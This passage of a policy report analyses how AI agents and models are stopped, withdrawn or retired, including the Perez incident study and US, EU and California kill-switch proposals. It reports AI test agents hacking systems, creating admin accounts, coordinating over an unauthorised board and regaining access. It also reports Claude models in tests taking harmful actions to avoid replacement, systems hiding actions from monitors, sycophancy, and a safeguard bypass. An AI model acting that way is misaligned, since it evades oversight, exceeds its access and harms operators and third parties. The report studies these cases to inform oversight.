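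The break-in at Hugging Face is a rough comparison. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but had concentrated on employees' use of the models for coding and monitored research tests like the one behind the break-in less closely. OpenAI caught the long-running model's misbehaviour itself, but connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had stopped them. This fits the view that monitoring explains the difference, but the test also involved hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, which would have made it more dangerous even with the same monitoring.

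OpenAI followed a similar sequence in August, when it paused much of its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company then assessed individual tasks before letting them resume with stronger isolation and wider monitoring. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Because OpenAI changed so many things at once, the August pause also can't show how much any one change mattered. It does show that a company with complete power to stop its own systems did not consider that power enough to restart them safely.

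### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The cases so far come from two leading developers with large security teams. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, covers a broader range of incidents, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. Perez used 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

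Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read every incident independently. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had finalized before applying them to the whole set, and decided the hardest cases himself.

In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, no person or mechanism stopped the system while it was causing harm. An apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but under Perez's rules the incident still counts as no stop.

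Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, and the rest came from government agencies, courts, and platforms or cloud providers. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages.

A stop was possible in principle in every incident. Of the 972 incidents in which no stop happened, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, somebody would first have had to create a way to stop the agent. Perez classified these 632 as lacking either the legal authority to order or carry out a stop, or the technology to do it.

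| Type of harm or system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that is not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

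The result for agents matters most here, but it comes from only 35 incidents. Of the 30 incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, and only six software agents, the category closest to the purchasing agent.

Sometimes the missing technology was a way to detect the hazard in time, rather than an off switch. Perez identifies this gap in two cases, the mall robot and a Tesla that drove under a white truck its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky. Some of the 340 unused stops may also have gone unused because nobody knew of the harm soon enough. The study records whether a stop occurred and what was missing, but not how much of the delay came from detection.

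Autonomous agents were also stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. People may watch agents more carefully, or agents may cause harm that is easier to see. Only two of the 1,213 cases involved resistance to a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. But the data end in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier.

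Using language models as coders makes the results somewhat uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two coders agreed on what had stopped the system, but they would have agreed on roughly 63% by chance because most incidents had no stop. They agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%, against about 41% by chance. Both coders can also be wrong when they agree, since language models often make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had chosen difficult ones, so the error rate across all incidents is probably lower.

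The finding that authority was missing more often than technology also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content on online platforms. He counted them as legal gaps because the platforms mainly lacked a legal duty to remove them. Someone who emphasised how hard such content is to detect automatically would call many of these gaps technical. Perez has no measure of how well the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical.

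The 80% figure is better supported, because Perez's rules mostly counted close cases against his own argument. Counting them the other way would raise the figure to about 86%. But the figure covers only reported incidents. A firm that stops a faulty agent before it does any harm has little reason to tell anybody, so the share of AI failures that someone stops is probably higher than in the database.

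### What can outlast a stop

Stopping one agent may not stop everything it has started. If it has ten helpers and a shutdown order has an independent 95% chance of reaching each one, all ten will stop only about 60% of the time. Suppose a firm detects the harm in an hour and takes ten minutes to stop the agent, but misses a helper that does harm at a tenth of the original rate for another 96 hours. The part of the loss that grows with time is then about nine times what it would have been if the firm had stopped the helper too.

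What agents leave behind can also remain dangerous after they stop running, because later agents can use it. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, along with six running programs, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. More than seven hours after they began stopping the runs, they deleted an account that an agent had created that afternoon. On the same day, agents using a different model had found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access.

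A firm has the best chance of finding such leftovers on its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. An organisation can act on the whole system without asking anyone only in the first case. OpenAI's agents had stored files in an account on an outside service and run code on machines that belonged to others, so halting the tests inside OpenAI could not by itself clean up everything.

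One remedy is to have each agent's mandate end at a fixed time unless somebody renews it. If a mandate lasts 24 hours and a fault begins at a random moment, the harm will last 12 hours on average even if nobody notices it, an eighth of the 96 hours in the original example. Unlike most ways to stop an agent, an expiry date needs no detection. It also avoids the problem of the auditor who skims as his contract runs out, provided the agent has no stake in continuing.

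The saving disappears if the firm renews the mandate automatically, since the same fault will probably return. Someone has to check the agent's work before each renewal, so a lifespan replaces constant monitoring with periodic reviews. Helpers must also expire with the agent that started them. If each helper gets its own 24 hours, an agent can start one in its last minute, and that helper can start another the next day.

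The break-in also shows that a useful time limit has to cover credentials and stored files as well as the agents. Hugging Face described the attack as coming from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The agents could pass messages and credentials to one another, so the campaign continued after individual runs had ended. Some of the credentials they obtained were valid for a year.

There is some evidence that giving agents less time would help. OpenAI found that its models were more likely to join the unauthorised message board the longer they were allowed to reason about a task. Impossible tasks may have been part of the reason. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that gave up sooner would have had less reason to look for a way out, but it would also have solved fewer of the hard but solvable tasks.

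An expiry date can also stop a system at a bad moment. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. Perez explains that this left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes could not hold the train alone. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, cutting off an AI agent while it is moving a company's records from one place to another could leave them incomplete in both. The company should decide in advance what state the agent must leave things in, and test whether it can still reach that state when the time runs out.

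## Legal powers to stop, and the withdrawal and retirement of deployed models

A company can usually stop its own AI agent without asking anyone. A government that wants to stop someone else's agent needs legal authority and evidence of danger, and the stop must not be so disruptive that officials are afraid to order it. Few laws provide that authority. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty texts on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The count gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major law, so it doesn't measure how many systems the rules cover.

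### Who may order a stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. That person must also be able to monitor the system and notice anomalies. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use if the system appears dangerous.

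Article 14 also requires a backup overseer for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, except in some police and border work. EU lawmakers evidently saw a need for monitoring and a second overseer even with a stop button. They have since postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

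The Act also gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It should have some evidence to act on, because developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

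The United States has no comparable federal law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill covers only systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering such a system to others. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the government no access to the company's servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order.

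A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is severe for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could lose more revenue by shutting down than it would pay in fines. The fine is therefore weakest against the largest developers, although their reputations and the courts would probably still make them comply.

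The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from July, would combine a power to halt AI development with outside audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that developers of the most capable models would have to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

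California has twice considered combining a kill switch with outside oversight. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch and accept outside safety audits. On September 18, 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, he asked state agencies to reconsider both ideas. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requests recommendations on a kill switch, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works, and on placing such organisations inside the developers' laboratories. The order does not itself impose a kill switch.

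The agencies' report followed in November. It recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents this alongside mandatory outside testing at every stage of a model's development and use. Officials could act only if the developer could not or would not contain the system, and they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

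| Measure | Who could order a stop | Monitoring in the same text | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Yes, by the deployer | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Yes, by the developer and the Commission | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Incident reports, and audits to check that a company has obeyed | A bill in a House committee |
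| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Yes, including outside audits | A bill awaiting revised text |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Yes, including continuous outside testing | A draft bill |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. If it does not, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it in January. His position will be stronger by then, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and his House colleagues have elected him caucus chair.

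California Governor Newsom wants legislators to pass his bill within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. If they do, the legal power to stop a model may take effect before independent verifiers are ready to monitor it, because Newsom's September order gives the state until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for organisations that want to become verifiers.

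The FRONTIER Act could also limit what California can require. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill as introduced would bar states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective.

### What the triggers require someone to notice

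Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Some of the main kinds of incident take more monitoring to discover than others.

| Incident | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages an instruction to shut down | Whether it really stopped, and if not, why |
| It hides its abilities or actions from monitors | What it did, from a source other than the monitor it deceived |
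| It pursues a goal its developer never intended | How its conduct over many tasks compares with its instructions |
| It gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Who or what opened the files |
| Its unintended conduct causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Whether the system caused the harm |

If no one were monitoring the system, only the deaths and the damage would come to light, and only after the harm had happened. Concealment is the hardest trigger to detect, because a monitor that the system has deceived will report that all is well. The government can then act only if a second monitor, using different evidence, detects the concealment. This part of the bill therefore depends on a backup overseer, which the bill does not appear to require.

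The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted two days, so a company that used the full period could report a similar attack long after it had ended. Because the duty to report begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, on its own it gives companies a reason not to look. The bill also would not have covered the break-in, which came out of a test and involved an unreleased model. It excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

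Homeland Security would write detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and these could fill some of the gaps. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler take a different approach in their proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the standards body NIST write guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents.

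California's recommendations would shorten the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The state's existing law, SB 53, requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so it could leave out a hack that hurt nobody.

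Under the recommendations, the state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This right to dismiss the overseer is much closer to Ting's result than any kill switch is. AI companies now hire their own auditors, and a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An auditor in that position risks losing work if it finds too many problems.

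The report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead. Auditors would then worry less about annoying a developer and more about the state. But the state would still have to detect careless audits, for instance by giving auditors a model with a known flaw and checking whether they find it.

### Misuse, disruption and the sponsors' answer

Critics doubt that the government would use a kill switch well. One is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that officials are very unlikely to solve a cyber intrusion with it and far more likely to use it wrongly. A power to switch off an information system also raises free speech concerns. In 2010 a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because it would have put too much control in one place.

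Thierer also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This seems a fair worry about a law that lists the abilities a switch must have. He also draws a comparison with commercial drones, where American companies waited years for approvals while China took the market. That comparison is less convincing, because the AI Kill Switch Act would not make anyone seek approval before releasing a model.

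The switch could also fail in the emergency it exists for. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, opens with a scenario in which an AI system has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. To work in that situation, the switch must run on equipment that the AI system does not control. It must also be hard for outsiders to operate, since anyone who broke into it could shut down every hospital and bank that used the model.

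The sponsors reply that somebody must be able to stop these systems, and that the law should set out who and how. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no current law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model. To limit disruption, the bill requires orders to be proportionate. Officials could first have a company disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power.

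Officials can also justify smaller measures with weaker evidence. Suppose a full shutdown would cost developers and customers $50 million, and the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of damage. A shutdown makes sense if the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. If disabling the model's hacking ability would prevent the same damage for $1 million, a chance above 0.1% is enough. This is a good argument for graduated orders, provided that officials know which ability to disable. California's requirement of compelling evidence could be too strict if courts took it to mean that a catastrophe must be likely, though there can also be compelling evidence of a 5% risk.

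*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The bills are fairly clear about who decides but much vaguer about evidence, which was the main point of dispute when the US government stopped a model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 had filters, called classifiers, that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

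Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

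The government cited the bypass but did not publish a specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the government's evidence was.

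Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and the government allowed the models back in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. Stopping the models was quick, and most of the disruption came from the time it took to agree on how to restart them. The forty texts in Perez's survey contain almost nothing about reaching such an agreement.

The withdrawal burdened both Anthropic and its users. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and had to build the new safeguard. Customers had to return to an older model or switch to a competitor. A firm that had just moved its invoice auditor to Fable 5 would have needed to test the substitute on forged invoices and rewrite instructions that no longer worked. The cyber-defenders using Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding weaknesses before criminals did.

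Anthropic claimed that other models could do the same work. If that was true, most users could replace Fable 5 easily, but so could an attacker, and the order protected very little. If it was false, the order may have prevented something serious, but users lost an ability they could not get elsewhere. Either way, the order probably disrupted users much less than withdrawing an established model would have, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days.

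The AI Kill Switch Act would allow officials to make a developer move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model. A stop would then cause less disruption, so officials would be more willing to order one. Like the second auditor who already knows the accounts, the backup makes the threat believable. But it would do the agent's work, not monitor the agent, so a firm would still need an overseer.

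The order did not interrupt any known harm, and the government did not replace the model, which came back with a better classifier. The order's clearest effect was on Anthropic, which had revenue to lose and fixed the problem within three weeks. A termination right can therefore be an effective incentive for a developer even if no AI system responds to it. But the government found out about the flaw only because researchers at another company had looked for it, and the new classifier blocked the bypass they had demonstrated, not necessarily others.

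*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent legal framework for using it. This weakens the critics' case against legislation. Officials who might misuse a kill switch can already use export controls, and they published no evidence when they did. That same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest because the government asked it to. A statute with standards of evidence and court review could restrain officials more than they are restrained now, as long as it replaced the improvised powers rather than adding to them.

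### Retiring a model on schedule

Developers withdraw most models for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers, saying the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

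A retirement schedule with 60 days' notice is too slow to interrupt an agent that is causing harm. If the purchasing agent's fraudulent payments cost $500 an hour, they would total $720,000 over the 60 days. Scheduled retirement also gives a model no incentive to work harder, because a model that will be retired in March whatever it does would gain nothing from the effort, even if it wanted to continue.

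Retirement can replace a model with a better one, but users may object, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. By OpenAI's measurements, on questions designed to draw out flattery, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, some because they relied on it for their work and others because they had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI began restoring it to paying customers within days.

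Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o again. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Users objected to losing a model that flattered them more, so their complaints show how much the replacement disrupted them but are not good evidence that the old model behaved better.

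OpenAI had dealt with flattery much faster a few months before GPT-5. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI withdrew the update because of the model's conduct, and this was easy because the previous version was ready and familiar. But its monitoring had failed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, and that it had set aside some testers' sense that the model was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

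Newer models are not always better behaved, as Sonnet 5's results in the shutdown tests showed. A developer that retires a model because of its age or running costs may therefore replace it with one that is worse in a way that matters to a particular customer. The customer has to test the new model before the old one is retired, and a notice period is valuable mainly because it gives the customer time to do this.

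Retirement is also often reversible. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement and asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued particular models.

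Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. It kept the model available to paying users of its Claude app and, on request, to software developers. It also gave the model a newsletter, after Opus 3 said in its interview that it wanted somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. Because Opus 3 remains in use, its retirement changed the company's product list more than it changed the model's operation.

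One of Anthropic's reasons for preserving the weights of retired models was safety. In some of its tests with invented scenarios, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other way to object took harmful actions to avoid it. If the weights are preserved, a model may lose less when it is retired and so have less reason to resist. This also makes the threat of termination a weaker incentive, but the developer gives up very little, because there is little sign that AI systems work better under that threat.

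Reversibility also helps the principal. The politician in Carpenter and Lewis's model waits for extra scandals before ending an agency because she cannot undo the decision. A developer that has kept an AI model's weights can restore it within days if it turns out not to have caused the problem, so the developer can reasonably withdraw it on weaker evidence. But customer pressure can also lead the developer to restore a model it was right to withdraw.

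### Products without a documented stop, and weights that nobody can recall

Laws and policies on stopping AI agents assume that someone has a working control. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 widely used agents, relying mainly on what their developers had published. They found no documented way to stop some autonomous agents, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that customers build with n8n. For some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

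Developers may have stop controls that they did not describe, or may have added them since. But a firm that has to look for the off switch during an emergency will lose time, and one that can only stop all its agents at once will hesitate. If it runs 200 agents and suspects one of paying a fraudulent supplier, stopping that agent also halts the work of the other 199. The firm should therefore be more confident that there is fraud before acting than if it could stop one agent alone, just as a government should require a higher probability of harm before ordering a full shutdown.

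A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every downloaded copy. It can stop offering the download, and websites and cloud providers can delete the copies they host, but anyone who already has the files can keep running and sharing them. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, lets Meta terminate the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. If the user ignores this, Meta can sue if it can find them, but it has no technical means of shutting the model down.

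The California report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. It recommends that developers plan shutdown procedures with cloud providers, and that independent organisations test whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Perez wants emergency authority over the infrastructure too, which would cover copies on rented machines but not those in someone's own building. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar connection, so it would apparently not cover a developer that only published weights.

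An open-weight model can be reliably stopped only before publication, so testing has to find the danger by then. After publication, the remaining defence is to protect the accounts and systems that a copy might attack. Users also benefit from having a model that cannot be taken away by a retirement schedule or a disputed order. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, for example, relied on an open-weight model, which no developer could have withdrawn halfway through.
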